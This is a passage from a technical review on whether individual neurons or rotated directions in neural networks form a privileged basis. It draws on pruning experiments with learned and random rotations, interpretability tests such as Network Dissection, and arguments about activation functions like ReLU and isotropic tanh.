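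The Llama models lose more than the OPT models. Ashkboos and colleagues attribute this to the Llama models' more even eigenvalues, which leave fewer axes with little activation.

SliceGPT omits a planned comparison with deleting the native columns or rows of smallest norm, because perplexity rose into the thousands after only a few deletions. It reports this result in one sentence and doesn't name the model. The increase may come from choosing coordinates by their norm rather than from using the native axes, since Kovaleva and colleagues could delete a few randomly chosen coordinates from BERT and similar models with almost no loss in performance.

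### A chosen rotation and a random one

Even a careful comparison of principal components with the native axes would not show whether the native axes are special, because axes fitted to the data should outperform almost any fixed basis.

Suppose a layer has two neurons with a total squared activation of 10 units, and a researcher deletes whichever axis carries less of it. The table shows how much squared activation the deletion removes in two cases, with the figure for random axes averaged over all rotations.

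| Activations | Neurons | Principal components | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second neuron always a third of the first | 1 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Both neurons always equal | 5 | 0 | 1.8 |

In both cases the activations lie on a line, so one principal component captures all the variation and deleting the other loses no information. The neurons are better than random axes in the first case and worse in the second, but principal components are better than the neurons in both. A chosen rotation that outperforms the neurons shows that they are not the best axes for compression, but testing whether they are better than arbitrary axes requires a random rotation.

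*Subspace Node Pruning* (Offergeld, van Gerven and Ahmad, 2024) also takes its basis from the data, by projecting activations into an orthogonal subspace without redundant activity. The method is therefore useful for compression but cannot serve as a random control.

### Learned rotations

Other methods train the rotation to make pruning easier. *RotPruner* (Chen and Wang, 2025) applies a learned rotation to language models. *Change-of-Basis Pruning via Rotational Invariance* (Ning and Rangaraju, 2025) groups it with methods that can remove either single weights or whole structures. *DenoiseRotator* (Gu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) says that *RotPruner* has promising results but does not explain why rotation helps.

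DenoiseRotator trains its rotations before any pruning takes place. It uses a score for each weight, such as

S_ij = W_ij² × (total squared activation of input j),

which estimates how much the layer's output would change without that weight. The method divides the scores in each row or column by their sum to get proportions p, and adjusts the rotation to minimize their entropy, −Σ p log p. Low entropy means that a few weights hold most of the importance. For example, if four weights each hold 25%, removing two loses half of the importance. If they hold 45, 45, 5 and 5%, removing the smallest two loses only 10%.

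Gu and colleagues rotate the residual stream in each layer and the values that pass through its attention block. The rotations start at the identity, which leaves the native axes unchanged. The results in the table use SparseGPT, a pruning method that removes single weights and adjusts the others to compensate. The "2:4" pattern requires two zeros in every group of four weights, which some hardware can exploit. All figures are perplexities on WikiText-2.

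| Model | Intact | 50% removed, native | 50% removed, learned rotation | 2:4, native | 2:4, learned rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 5.95 | 6.94 | 6.38 | 9.71 | 7.30 |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.14 | 9.57 | 7.60 | 17.67 | 10.01 |
| Llama 3 70B | 2.86 | 5.99 | 4.61 | 10.97 | 6.25 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 3.88 | 4.94 | 4.78 | 7.19 | 5.85 |

With half of its weights removed, Llama 3 8B averaged 66.9% accuracy on five reasoning tasks when pruned on the native axes and 69.6% when pruned with the learned rotation. The intact model averaged 72.7%. Most of the improvement in perplexity came in the first 100 of the 2,000 training steps, when perplexity fell from 9.57 to 7.70 and entropy fell by 13%.

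At the same pruning ratio, the rotated model is larger because the rotations that the weights cannot absorb add about 0.5 billion parameters to Llama 3 8B, or 6.7% of its original size. This gives it an advantage that the pruning ratio does not reflect.

Neither SliceGPT nor DenoiseRotator rotates the MLP hidden layer. The native axes they improve on are mostly residual-stream coordinates, so their success is not evidence against the importance of MLP neurons.

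### An activation function that allows rotation

Ning and Rangaraju tried to make the hidden neurons of an image classifier rotatable as well. One option is a radial activation function, f(|x|)x, which multiplies the whole vector by a number that depends only on its length. It meets the condition for absorbing a rotation, but it cannot move a vector off its original line. If the previous layer has d neurons, the activations therefore span at most d + 1 dimensions, and any neurons beyond that number add nothing.

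To loosen this limit, they split the activation space into two perpendicular subspaces, U and V, and write x = x_U + x_V. Their two-subspace radial activation is

σ(x) = αx_U + βx_V,

where the multipliers α and β depend only on the lengths of x_U and x_V.

Rotating x_U within U, or x_V within V, does not change either length or either multiplier, so the weights can absorb these rotations, but not one that mixes U with V. The activations can now occupy up to 2(d + 1) dimensions.

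For their experiments, Ning and Rangaraju chose

α = 1/(1 + e^(−5(r − 0.5))) and β = 1/(1 + e^(−5(r − 0.7))), with r = |x_U|/|x|.

If x_U has length 3 and x_V has length 4, then r is 0.6, and the function multiplies x_U by about 0.62 and x_V by about 0.38.

They trained VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 with this function and found principal components separately within each subspace. They then scored the axes by total activation, removed the same share from every layer, and compared the result with pruning the neurons of the same network. They used an ordinary ReLU version as a control. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after fine-tuning, which is further training that lets the remaining weights adapt.

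| Parameters removed | ReLU neurons | Two-subspace neurons | Two-subspace principal components |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94.5 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| 30%, before fine-tuning | 82.5 | 85.4 | 89.6 |
| 50%, before fine-tuning | 50.5 | 58.4 | 89.0 |
| 70%, before fine-tuning | 18.6 | 10.0 | 85.1 |
| 70%, after fine-tuning | 92.3 | 85.7 | 88.2 |
| 90%, after fine-tuning | 89.5 | 71.1 | 79.6 |

Ning and Rangaraju estimate that rotation increased the share of parameters that could be reliably pruned without fine-tuning from roughly 30% to 70%. But after fine-tuning, the ReLU network pruned along its neurons was more accurate than the rotated network at every pruning ratio they tested.

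Before pruning, the two-subspace network was 4.52 percentage points less accurate than the ReLU control. Differences other than the activation function may have contributed. Ning and Rangaraju also replaced max pooling with average pooling and batch normalization with RMSNorm, because the originals would have prevented free rotation. They trained the two networks with different optimizers and did not tune the initial weights for the new activation function. Changing one component at a time would show how much each contributes.

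The pruning comparison within the two-subspace network avoids these problems because both columns come from the same trained weights. But the architecture treats all axes within a subspace almost alike, so the neurons there may be little better than random axes. The experiment shows that principal components are good axes to prune, but it doesn't test whether they would beat neurons in a network whose activation function favours neurons.

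### The closest experiment to a random control

In *Prune-then-Quantize or Quantize-then-Prune?*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) pruned Llama 3 8B with and without a rotation from QuaRot, a method designed for quantization (storing a model's numbers with fewer bits) rather than pruning. QuaRot uses Hadamard matrices, whose entries all have the same magnitude, so each new axis mixes all the old ones equally and spreads outliers over many coordinates.

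They tested SparseGPT and SLEB, which removes whole attention or MLP blocks. The table gives perplexity on WikiText-2, which is 6.14 for the intact model.

| Share removed | SparseGPT, native | SparseGPT, rotated | SLEB, native | SLEB, rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.16 | 6.21 | 8.79 | 8.83 |
| 20% | 6.33 | 6.63 | 25.29 | 25.30 |
| 30% | 6.89 | 8.50 | 61.50 | 61.90 |
| 40% | 8.48 | 98.21 | 92.85 | 93.26 |

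Kim and colleagues identify two possible causes of the extra damage. Pruning leaves some of the rotation's matrices in the model, which adds numerical error, and the rotation also changes which weights SparseGPT selects. SLEB has the first problem but does not select single weights. Since rotation hardly affected SLEB, most of the extra damage with SparseGPT probably comes from pruning weights in a less suitable basis.

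This is some evidence that the native axes are better than arbitrary ones for removing single weights. Together with DenoiseRotator's results on the same model, it suggests that the native axes are worse for pruning than a rotation trained for it, but better than a rotation chosen without regard to pruning. However, the two studies used different sample texts and pruning ratios, and neither removed whole axes, so the result does not apply directly to neurons.

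A single rotation is also a weak control. *SpinQuant* (2024) tested 100 random rotations of Llama 2 7B before reducing its weights and activations to four bits. The best rotation gave an average accuracy 13 points higher than the worst. Even among random Hadamard rotations, the gap was as large as 6 points. Pruning may be less sensitive to the choice of rotation, but a researcher would need to test many rotations to find out.

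SliceGPT's procedure could directly test the residual stream for a privileged basis, since the weights can absorb any orthogonal matrix. A researcher would replace the principal components with many random rotations, score the axes of each by total squared activation, delete the same fraction, and compare the results with those for the unrotated stream. The weights cannot absorb a rotation of the MLP neurons, but the test does not require a smaller model, so the researcher can delete the lowest-scoring rotated directions with the ablation formula and leave the matrices at full size.

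## Whether neurons are easier to interpret than rotated directions

Ablation and pruning tests show how much a network depends on an axis, but not whether a person could describe what the axis responds to. An early test did not support the claim that neurons are easier to interpret than random directions. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) used images that the network had not seen in training, and compared those that most strongly activated single neurons (the largest values of eᵢ·h for neuron i) with those that scored highest along random directions (the largest values of v·h for direction v).

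Szegedy and colleagues compared the images that most activated single neurons with those that most activated random directions, in a classifier of handwritten digits and in AlexNet, and judged the results by eye. In the digit classifier, one neuron's top images were 0s, 5s and 6s, which share a round lower stroke. The top images for one random direction were almost all 5s, and those for another were all 2s. In both networks, the images for a random direction seemed to have as much in common as the images for a neuron. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the native basis is no better than a random one for inspecting a layer, and that the layer's information lies in the activation space as a whole.

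Szegedy and colleagues did not use blind raters or a numerical score. The digit classifier is also an easy case because there are only ten digits, so the top images for almost any direction are likely to show the same one or two. They noted that this kind of inspection doesn't explain how a layer behaves on the rest of its inputs. Morcos and Leavitt, in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, later argued that the field relies too much on intuitions built from individual examples, and used single-neuron methods as one of their two case studies.

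### Scoring neurons against labelled concepts

*Network Dissection* replaced the viewer's impression with a large set of labelled images. The labels cover 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes, and most of them mark the exact pixels where the concept appears. The method scores a channel in five steps:

1. Record the channel's activation at every position in every image, and find the threshold that only the highest 0.5% of these values exceed.
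2. Enlarge each activation map to the size of its image and mark the region above the threshold.
3. For each concept, compare the marked region M with the labelled region L by computing their intersection over union (IoU), which is the area in both M and L divided by the area in either, with each area summed over the images.
4. Assign the channel the concept with the highest IoU, and call it a detector of that concept if the IoU is above 0.04.
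5. Count the different concepts that the layer's channels detect. These are its unique detectors.

Suppose the images contain 120 equal-sized patches that show beds. A channel marks 100 patches, 80 of which show beds. The union contains 100 + 120 − 80 = 140 patches, so the IoU is 80/140, or 0.57. If only 45 of the marked patches showed beds, the IoU would be 45/175, or 0.26.

The cut-off of 0.04 is stricter than it looks because a channel marks only a small area. If the marked region covers 0.5% of the pixels, a concept that covers more than 12.5% of them cannot reach an IoU of 0.04, however well the channel tracks it. The researchers found that other cut-offs changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks they compared.

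They then applied the method to conv5 of AlexNet, trained on photographs of scenes, before and after a random rotation of its 256 channels. The rotated basis had 80% fewer unique detectors than the native one. With partial rotations Qᵅ, the number fell as α rose from 0 to 1. If interpretable directions were common throughout the activation space, rotation would have changed which concepts the axes detect but not how many.

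*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, an extended version of the study, repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one trained on scenes and the other on ImageNet. The number of detectors fell substantially in both, and it fell further in the network trained on scenes, which started with more.

The method examines only the positive end of each axis, so it may miss concepts in the rotated basis. Neurons after a ReLU have no negative end, but a rotated direction can take large negative values that might also track a concept. In a random basis, u and −u are equally likely, so the negative ends should detect about as many concepts as the positive ends. Counting both could at most double the rotated total on average, from 20% of the native count to 40%.

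The count includes each concept only once, so it could also fall because several rotated axes detect the same concept. However, the extended study compared the best channel with the best rotated direction for each of five concepts, and the channel had the higher IoU for most of them.

The automatic labels are an imperfect substitute for human judgement. Raters saw fifteen images for each channel, with the activating patches highlighted, and judged whether a phrase described most of them. For conv5 channels that people could interpret, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of labels written by other people. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. The method also gives a low score to any channel or rotated direction that responds to a concept missing from its list. The raters saw only channels, so their answers do not show whether people would find rotated directions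 harder to describe.

### Why the two tests disagree

Szegedy and colleagues looked at the few images with the highest activations, while *Network Dissection* scored the top 0.5% of positions in roughly 60,000 images, an area equal to about 300 whole images. A direction can look consistent in the images that activate it most but mixed at lower activations.

Suppose one neuron responds to beds and another to waterfalls, each with activations from 0 to 10, and no patch activates both. On the direction u = (0.8, 0.6), bed patches score up to 8 and waterfall patches up to 6, so every patch that activates the bed neuron above 7.5 outranks every waterfall patch. If there are at least fifteen such patches, the top fifteen all show beds, and a viewer would probably call u a bed detector. But a threshold of 4 on u also includes every patch that activates the waterfall neuron above about 6.7, which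 lowers the IoU for beds.

In one such case from the extended study, the images that most strongly activated a rotated direction consistently showed heads, but the direction's IoU over the whole dataset was lower than that of the best head-detecting channel. Both sets of observations can therefore be correct. Random directions often have coherent top images, but neurons match named concepts more closely over a wider range of activations.

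The neuron axes in this layer also differ from rotated directions in ablation tests. Zhou and colleagues found that deleting a channel in conv5 of AlexNet reduces accuracy on individual classes more than deleting a rotated direction does.

### Principal components in AlexNet

Rotated directions chosen from the data can be easier to interpret than neurons. In *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues compared AlexNet's neurons with the principal components of the same layers, using values from before the activation function. They chose a series of points along each axis, found the image patches whose activations lay closest to each point, and displayed the patches in order.

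In the user study, 22 participants saw two versions of each display, one in the correct order and one shuffled, and chose the version that seemed to change smoothly from left to right. Guessing would be right half the time. In every layer, participants did better on average with principal components than with neurons. The differences were largest in the second convolutional layer and the first two fully connected layers.

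Dey and colleagues also found that 42 principal components accounted for 80% of the variance in the first fully connected layer's activations, while matching this took the 2,782 highest-variance neurons. In most layers, deleting the highest-variance principal components also reduced accuracy more than deleting the highest-variance neurons.

These results don't contradict *Network Dissection*. As in the pruning studies, principal components can do better than neurons even if neurons do better than arbitrary axes. Comparing neurons with arbitrary axes would require adding randomly rotated axes to the same user study.

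The displays may also favour axes with high variance. Let a be a patch's activation vector, measured from the layer's mean. Its squared distance from the point at position t on axis u is

(u·a − t)² + |a − (u·a)u|².

Only the first term depends on t. If the activations vary little along u, the second term mostly determines which patches are closest, so nearly the same patches appear at every position and participants see no smooth change. In a layer with thousands of neurons, a single neuron or a random direction usually carries a small share of the variance. This calculation, which is not from the paper, suggests that part of the advantage of principal components may come from how the displays are made.

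The two studies also test an axis for different properties. A neuron that responds only to beds is a good detector, but it may give a poor display because the patches below its active range may have nothing in common. Patches are easy to order along an axis that runs gradually from smooth surfaces to busy patterns, although that axis may not match any concept on a list.

### Written explanations of language model neurons

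Text has no equivalent of the labelled regions in an image, so researchers have used language models as judges. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 passages marked with the activations of a GPT-2 neuron, and GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of what the neuron responds to. A model that saw only the explanation then predicted the neuron's activations on text. The explanation's score was based on the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

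Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability*, a summary of the work by Bills and colleagues, describes the scores as generally quite low, and lower for neurons in deeper layers. The scores were more encouraging when the test text combined random passages with ones that strongly activated the neuron. As a baseline, Bills and colleagues also predicted each activation from the neuron's average activation on that token, ignoring the surrounding words.

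One search for directions that are easier to explain than neurons starts from a random direction, then alternates between writing an explanation of the current direction and adjusting the direction to raise the explanation's score. Because the search optimizes the direction, a high score shows that explainable directions exist outside the native basis, but it doesn't show how a typical rotated direction compares with a neuron.

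A simple model predicts how unoptimized random directions should score if the neurons were the meaningful units. Suppose the neurons vary independently and with equal variance, and an explanation predicts neuron i perfectly. The correlation between the prediction and the coordinate along u is then

correlation = uᵢ,

the entry of u for that neuron. In a layer of 1,000 neurons, the largest entry of a random direction is around 0.1, so even the best explanation of a single neuron would score only about 0.1 on the direction. If features instead lay in directions unrelated to the neurons, then neurons and random directions would receive similar scores. Real neurons are correlated with one another, which would raise the scores of random directions and narrow the gap.

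The correlation score can also be high for an explanation that captures only part of a neuron's behaviour. The team's explanations were too broad. For example, if a neuron responds to trains but not to cars or aircraft, the explanation "words about travel" may still predict the right activations on most passages about trains.

### Single coordinates of the residual stream

De Varda and colleagues avoided written explanations by measuring how well single axes track properties that linguists had already labelled. They also compared axes across models, which requires no human labels. They treat these as separate questions because an axis can recur in many models without corresponding to anything a person would recognize.

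The 12 language models have between 124 million and 3 billion parameters. Nine are transformers from the GPT-2, Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Pythia families, and three are Mamba models, which process text without attention. The axes are the coordinates of the residual stream, not MLP neurons.

The test works the same way for every target, whether the target is a coordinate of another model or a linguistic property. For a target y and the model's coordinates x₁, …, xₙ:

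1. On the training items, find the coordinate xᵢ with the largest absolute correlation with y.
2. Keep that choice, and measure the correlation between xᵢ and y on new items, reversing its sign if the training correlation was negative.
3. Repeat both steps after a random rotation of the coordinates, and average the results over ten rotations.

The comparison between models used 627 sentences and matched each of the other models with a 160-million-parameter Pythia model. Rotation lowered the average correlation from 0.27 to 0.25, a difference of 0.021 before rounding (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.027). One of the 12 pairs was two copies of the Pythia model trained from different random seeds. Their correlation was the highest of any pair, at 0.30, but rotation lowered it by about as much as it did for the other pairs.

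A correlation of 0.27 means that two matched coordinates share about 7% of their variance. Rotation removes less than a tenth of the correlation, so much of the agreement between models does not depend on the native axes. One likely reason is that activations vary mostly along a few shared dimensions, so an arbitrary axis captures some of the same variation.

The pattern also held for brain scans of people reading the same sentences. De Varda and colleagues matched small regions of the brain's language network to single model coordinates and found average correlations of 0.065 and 0.071 in two experiments. Randomly rotating the coordinates lowered these averages to 0.054 and 0.052, and the correlation fell for every model in both experiments.

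The linguistic properties are the most relevant to the interpretability claim because people can state what they mean. The table gives the average drop in correlation after a random rotation and the number of models in which the correlation fell.

| Property | Average drop after rotation | Models with a drop, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether an invented word has the right ending | 0.038 | 11 |
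| Whether a sentence is grammatical | 0.018 | 12 |
| Whether a thing belongs to the named category | 0.046 | 10 |
| How strongly a word relates to each of six senses | 0.054 | 11 |
| How pleasant, exciting and controllable a word's meaning is | 0.032 | 9 |

De Varda and colleagues used the kurtosis of the weights, which is high when a few weights are much larger than the rest, to show that their linear models put weight on fewer native axes than rotated ones. They first gave every coordinate the same variance, so that outlier coordinates would not distort the weights, and then compared the native axes with ten random rotations. The weights show which coordinates a researcher can use to extract information, but later layers may use different ones.

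### A learned effect, and a better basis

De Varda and colleagues tracked the advantage of native over rotated axes through training in Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. At each of 29 points in training, they compared two models of the same size trained from different random seeds. The advantage averaged 0.003 before training, too small to distinguish from zero, and 0.014 at the end. Most of the growth came after about step 30,000 of 143,000.

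De Varda and colleagues suggest that a coordinate may inherit its behaviour from a few MLP neurons that write to it, and mention the Adam optimizer as a possible cause.

De Varda and colleagues started from the native axes, used gradient descent to find a rotation that raised the matching score, and tested it on new items. The optimized rotation did better than the native basis in all 12 models on every target. For linguistic properties and for other models' coordinates, the improvement was much larger than the gap between the native and random axes. They therefore call the native axes "partially canonical".

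One rotation fitted to all 16 language tasks together did about as well as a separate rotation for each property, so the result doesn't depend on fitting each property separately. The tasks cover 23 properties, counting each kind of rating separately, and even the smallest model has hundreds of coordinates, so a rotation can give each property its own axis and leave most axes free. The single rotation's success shows that these properties mostly lie in directions other than the native axes. It doesn't show that a rotation could make every axis interpretable, which would be impossible under superposition.

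### The contrast with vision networks

The matching method comes from Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*. They point out that many popular methods in neuroscience compare the geometry of whole populations of neurons and ignore what single neurons respond to, and they ask whether those responses are arbitrary. According to De Varda and colleagues, Khosla and colleagues (2026) found that the advantage of native axes in vision networks also appeared in networks trained on sounds and in the sensory areas of the brain. The native basis was also much closer to the best possible rotation in convolutional networks and human perceptual areas than it is in language models.

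De Varda and colleagues suggest that language may require a network to use the same coordinates for many purposes, from grammar to meaning, which would leave fewer of them aligned with a single property. The difference may also come from the architecture. Convolutional networks normally apply an activation function to each channel, while the language model tests used the residual stream, which has no such function. Running the same test on MLP neurons would help distinguish between the two explanations.

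In *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025) describe axes in the brain that respond selectively to faces, places or food in the same way from person to person. They raise the possibility that these axes reflect the categories' biological importance. Biological importance cannot directly explain privileged axes in an artificial network, although the choice of training images and labels might favour similar categories.

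### Readable directions and important directions

Being easy to interpret and being important are different properties, and a direction can have either without the other. Inspecting a direction u shows only how u·h, the coordinate along u, varies across inputs. The first-order damage from deleting u also depends on u·g, the rate at which the loss changes along u. If the later layers don't use a direction, u·g is zero and deleting the direction does no damage to first order, even if it tracks a concept perfectly. Deleting a direction with large values of both u·h and u·g can do serious damage, even if the direction responds to a mixture of unrelated things.

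Researchers tested GPT-4's explanations of neurons in GPT-2 XL and found that even the most confident ones had high error rates as descriptions. Intervening on the neurons also had little or no effect on the concepts that the explanations named, although redundancy could produce a similar result if other neurons carry the same information.

Some neurons that Morcos and colleagues studied were important even though their confusing responses made them hard to interpret. Similarly, deleting BERT's outlier coordinates causes a large loss, but this doesn't show what concept, if any, those coordinates track.

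The rotation experiment in *Network Dissection* separates interpretability from performance more clearly. The rotation removes most of the detectors, but the next layer can undo it and keep accuracy the same. A network's accuracy therefore doesn't determine how many detectors it has, although the two may rise together in practice. In the extended study, networks with more object detectors tended to provide better features for classifying other sets of images.

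An axis's interpretability score can make its ablation result more informative. If a neuron is labeled as a bed detector and deleting it mainly harms accuracy on bedrooms, the label helps explain the damage, which is in turn evidence that the network uses what the label describes. A researcher could run the same check on rotated directions by using each direction's best label to predict which class its deletion should harm most, then comparing how often such predictions are right for neurons and for rotated directions.

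## What activation functions and dropout contribute

In AlexNet, single channels match labelled concepts better than rotated directions do, and deleting a channel hurts performance on individual classes more than deleting a rotated direction does. The most likely causes are operations that act on each neuron separately. Activation functions do this whenever the network runs, and dropout does it during training.

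### The condition for having no preferred axes

Let z be the vector of values that enters an activation function σ. The function has no preferred axes if

σ(Qz) = Qσ(z) for every vector z and every orthogonal matrix Q.

Rotating and then applying σ gives the same result as applying σ and then rotating, so the weights on either side can absorb any rotation, as they can in a linear network.

ReLU fails this test. The table starts from z = (1, −1), rotates it, applies ReLU and rotates the result back.

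| Rotation | Rotated vector | After ReLU | Rotated back |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, −1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 45° anticlockwise | (1.41, 0) | (1.41, 0) | (1, −1) |
| 45° clockwise | (0, −1.41) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

A function without preferred axes would give the same final vector in all three rows. ReLU leaves the vector unchanged after the anticlockwise rotation but sets it to zero after the clockwise one.

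ReLU does satisfy the condition when Q only swaps neurons. Tanh, which maps each value to between −1 and 1, also satisfies it when Q flips signs, because tanh(−t) = −tanh(t). Swaps and sign flips reorder or reverse the native axes without mixing them.

The only functions that satisfy the condition for every Q are those that multiply the whole vector by a number that depends on its length:

σ(z) = g(|z|)z.

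To see why, suppose σ(z) had a part perpendicular to z. Some reflection reverses that part but leaves z unchanged. The condition then requires σ(z) to be unchanged too, so the perpendicular part must be zero and σ(z) lies along z. The multiplier can depend only on the length of z because z can be rotated into any other vector of the same length. The two-subspace activation function that Ning and Rangaraju used for pruning meets the condition only for rotations within each subspace.

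Bird (2026) calls functions of this kind "isotropic" in *Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies*. Isotropic tanh, for example, applies tanh to a vector's length and keeps its direction. Ordinary tanh turns (3, 4) into about (1, 1), while isotropic tanh turns it into about (0.6, 0.8). The two functions agree on vectors that lie along a native axis.

Bird trained small image classifiers with isotropic tanh and rotated the inputs and outputs of a 100-neuron layer so that each input axis fed exactly one output axis. The rotation changed the networks' outputs by less than 0.001%, about as much as rounding error would. Removing the 50 weakest new axes changed the outputs by 3 to 4%, and removing 75 changed them by about 60%. The experiment confirms that the weights can absorb the rotation, but Bird did not set out to show that isotropic tanh makes a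 competitive classifier.

### Gated MLP layers

Many current language models, including the Llama family, use gated MLPs, in which neuron i has the activation SiLU(aᵢ) × bᵢ. Both SiLU and the multiplication act on each neuron separately, and the multiplication would single out the native axes even without SiLU.

For example, let a and b both be (1, 0). Multiplying them entry by entry gives (1, 0). If we first rotate both by 45 degrees, each becomes (0.71, 0.71) and their product is (0.5, 0.5). Rotating this back gives (0.71, 0) instead of (1, 0).

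Swapping two neurons in a gated layer still has no effect on the output, and neither does multiplying bᵢ by a constant and dividing the neuron's outgoing weights by the same constant. The constant can be −1, so it is arbitrary whether a gated neuron's activation is positive or negative when its feature is present. Researchers who inspect only the inputs with the highest activations may therefore miss what the neuron responds to.

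### Why ReLU gives features a reason to align

The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues show why ReLU encourages features to align with neurons. One version compresses the features x into a smaller hidden vector h and then reconstructs them:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Replacing W with QW, where Q is orthogonal, doesn't change the model's output, because (QW)ᵀ(QW) = WᵀW. The hidden layer therefore has no preferred axes, even though the output has a ReLU. The other version also applies a ReLU to the hidden layer, giving h = ReLU(Wx), which removes the symmetry.

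A calculation that is not from the paper shows how misalignment between features and neurons can harm reconstruction. In a network with two features, two hidden neurons and no bias, reconstruction is perfect if each feature has its own neuron. If the features are rotated by 45 degrees, to (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), reconstruction is still perfect without the hidden ReLU. With the ReLU, activating only the second feature gives h = (0, 0.71), because ReLU sets the negative entry to zero. The output is then 0.5 for both features, so it doesn't show which one was present.

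This explains why each feature takes its own neuron when there are enough neurons. With ten features and five hidden neurons, however, one neuron per feature would leave five features out. When features were rarest, the networks instead represented features with pairs of neurons.

Pairs can work because five neurons form ten pairs, enough for each feature to have its own. Suppose each feature activates both neurons of its pair with weight 1, its output reads from the same two neurons with weight 1, and every output has a bias of −1. When one feature is active at strength 1, its own output receives 2, the outputs of the six features that share a neuron with it receive 1, and the other three outputs receive 0. After the bias and the output ReLU, the active feature's output is 1 and all the others are 0. None of these weights are negative, so the hidden ReLU leaves the neurons' values unchanged.

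The code fails when several features are active at once. If the feature on neurons 1 and 2 and the feature on neurons 3 and 4 are both present, the outputs for four absent features, such as the one on neurons 1 and 3, are also 1. When each feature is active half of the time, an active feature is almost never alone, but when each is active 5% of the time, it is alone about 63% of the time. Sharing neurons therefore becomes worthwhile as features become rarer, even though the ReLU doesn't change.

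Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, give a geometric argument for why ReLU makes some neurons easier to interpret than others. With three neurons, the signs of the inputs divide the space into eight regions. ReLU leaves the all-positive region unchanged and sends the all-negative region to zero. It flattens the three regions with two positive inputs onto planes and the three with one positive input onto axes. A neuron that is active alone has to represent everything in its region by itself, so Klindt and colleagues predicted that neurons that are often active alone would be easier to interpret.

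Klindt and colleagues tested this in an early layer of a ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-10. They used an automatic measure of visual similarity to score each neuron by how alike its five most activating images were. Neurons whose activity rose and fell with the rest of the layer had lower scores, as predicted. The result is only a correlation, and in a layer of 256 neurons an input is unlikely to activate just one, so the argument can apply only to some degree. They also grouped similar activation vectors and found other directions that scored higher than the neurons.

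### Moving the preferred axes

If activation functions cause alignment, then moving a function's preferred axes away from the neurons should move the features too. *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, another paper by Bird, tested this in small autoencoders. One had a middle layer of 24 neurons and an activation function that applied tanh along 48 chosen directions instead of along the neurons.

To detect alignment, the method rotates a cone through the planes defined by pairs of the chosen directions. The cone extends about 26 degrees on each side of its centre. At each angle, the method measures the share of activation vectors inside the cone. This share would stay steady if the vectors were evenly spread, but would rise and fall if they clustered around the chosen directions.

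The count rose and fell in the trained networks but not in the untrained ones. In some planes, the peaks contained around 90% of the data, while in many others the count stayed close to zero, so the activations used only some of the available directions. The activations did not align with the neurons when the activation function singled out other directions. No activation function came directly before the measured layer, so the clusters came from the learned weights rather than from tanh squeezing its own outputs.

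*Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* compared autoencoders using ordinary tanh with autoencoders using isotropic tanh, which has no preferred axes. The rest of the training setup had no preferred axes either. The paper used autoencoders rather than classifiers because a classifier's output has one coordinate per class, which might impose its own axes. Activations tended to form dense clusters arranged around the native axes with ordinary tanh, but usually stayed spread out with isotropic tanh. Versions of leaky ReLU gave similar results.

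Together, these experiments are good evidence that an activation function can cause alignment by itself. They don't show how much of the alignment in an ordinary network it causes, because they were designed to exclude the other possible sources. Preliminary results also linked the clusters to higher reconstruction error, so alignment may have a drawback.

### Rotating a trained network before its activation functions

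Brown and colleagues rotated the values entering the activation functions of their CIFAR-10 classifier, Myrtle-CNN, froze the rotated layers, and retrained the rest. The network was then about as inaccurate as if the frozen layers had never been trained. The test requires freezing these layers because they might otherwise learn weights that undo the rotation.

The loss of accuracy could partly come from damage building up from one rotated layer to the next, so they also rotated and froze only one layer at a time, and error still rose significantly.

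After a rotation, a trained layer does no better than a random one. The rotation keeps all the information in the layer's values, but each ReLU now receives a random mixture of those values instead of the one it received in training. Much of what the layer learned therefore seems to lie in which combinations of inputs reach each activation function.

The axes matter because the weights have adapted to them. If the rotation had been in place from the start of training, the layer could have learned weights that compensated for it, so the result does not mean that some directions are better than others before training.

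### How this differs from deleting rotated directions

Brown and colleagues' test and the ablation test both use random rotations, but they can give different answers. A network with two hidden neurons that computes the absolute value of a number x shows why:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

The values before the ReLUs are (x, −x). Rotating them by 45 degrees anticlockwise gives (1.41x, 0). After the ReLUs, every negative x gives (0, 0), so no later layer can recover its absolute value. The same loss happens for half of all rotations, because the two ReLU inputs then have the same sign or one input is zero. For the other half, retraining the next layer is enough to restore the right answer.

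We can also leave the network unchanged and delete directions after the ReLUs, where the activations are (x, 0) for positive x and (0, −x) for negative x. Deleting either neuron makes the output zero for half of the inputs. Deleting the direction (1, 1)/√2 makes it zero for every input, and deleting (1, −1)/√2 changes nothing. If positive and negative inputs are equally common, the average damage is the same in both bases, but the most damaging direction is (1, 1)/√2 rather than either neuron.

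This network cannot work without axes for its ReLUs, but its neurons would not appear unusually important in an ablation test. Rotating the inputs to the activation function tests whether the computation depends on the axes, and deleting directions from its output tests how later layers use the result. Brown and colleagues' finding is therefore strong evidence that the trained network uses its native axes, but it does not replace the ablation comparison.

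### Why a privileged basis need not be unique

The trained network depended on its axes, but Brown and colleagues found that networks trained from different starting weights did not converge on the same neurons. These results are compatible because an activation function singles out a set of axes without determining which features align with them.

The absolute value can again serve as an example. For inputs between −c and c, another network with two hidden neurons computes the same function:

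|x| = 2 ReLU(x) − ReLU(x + c) + c.

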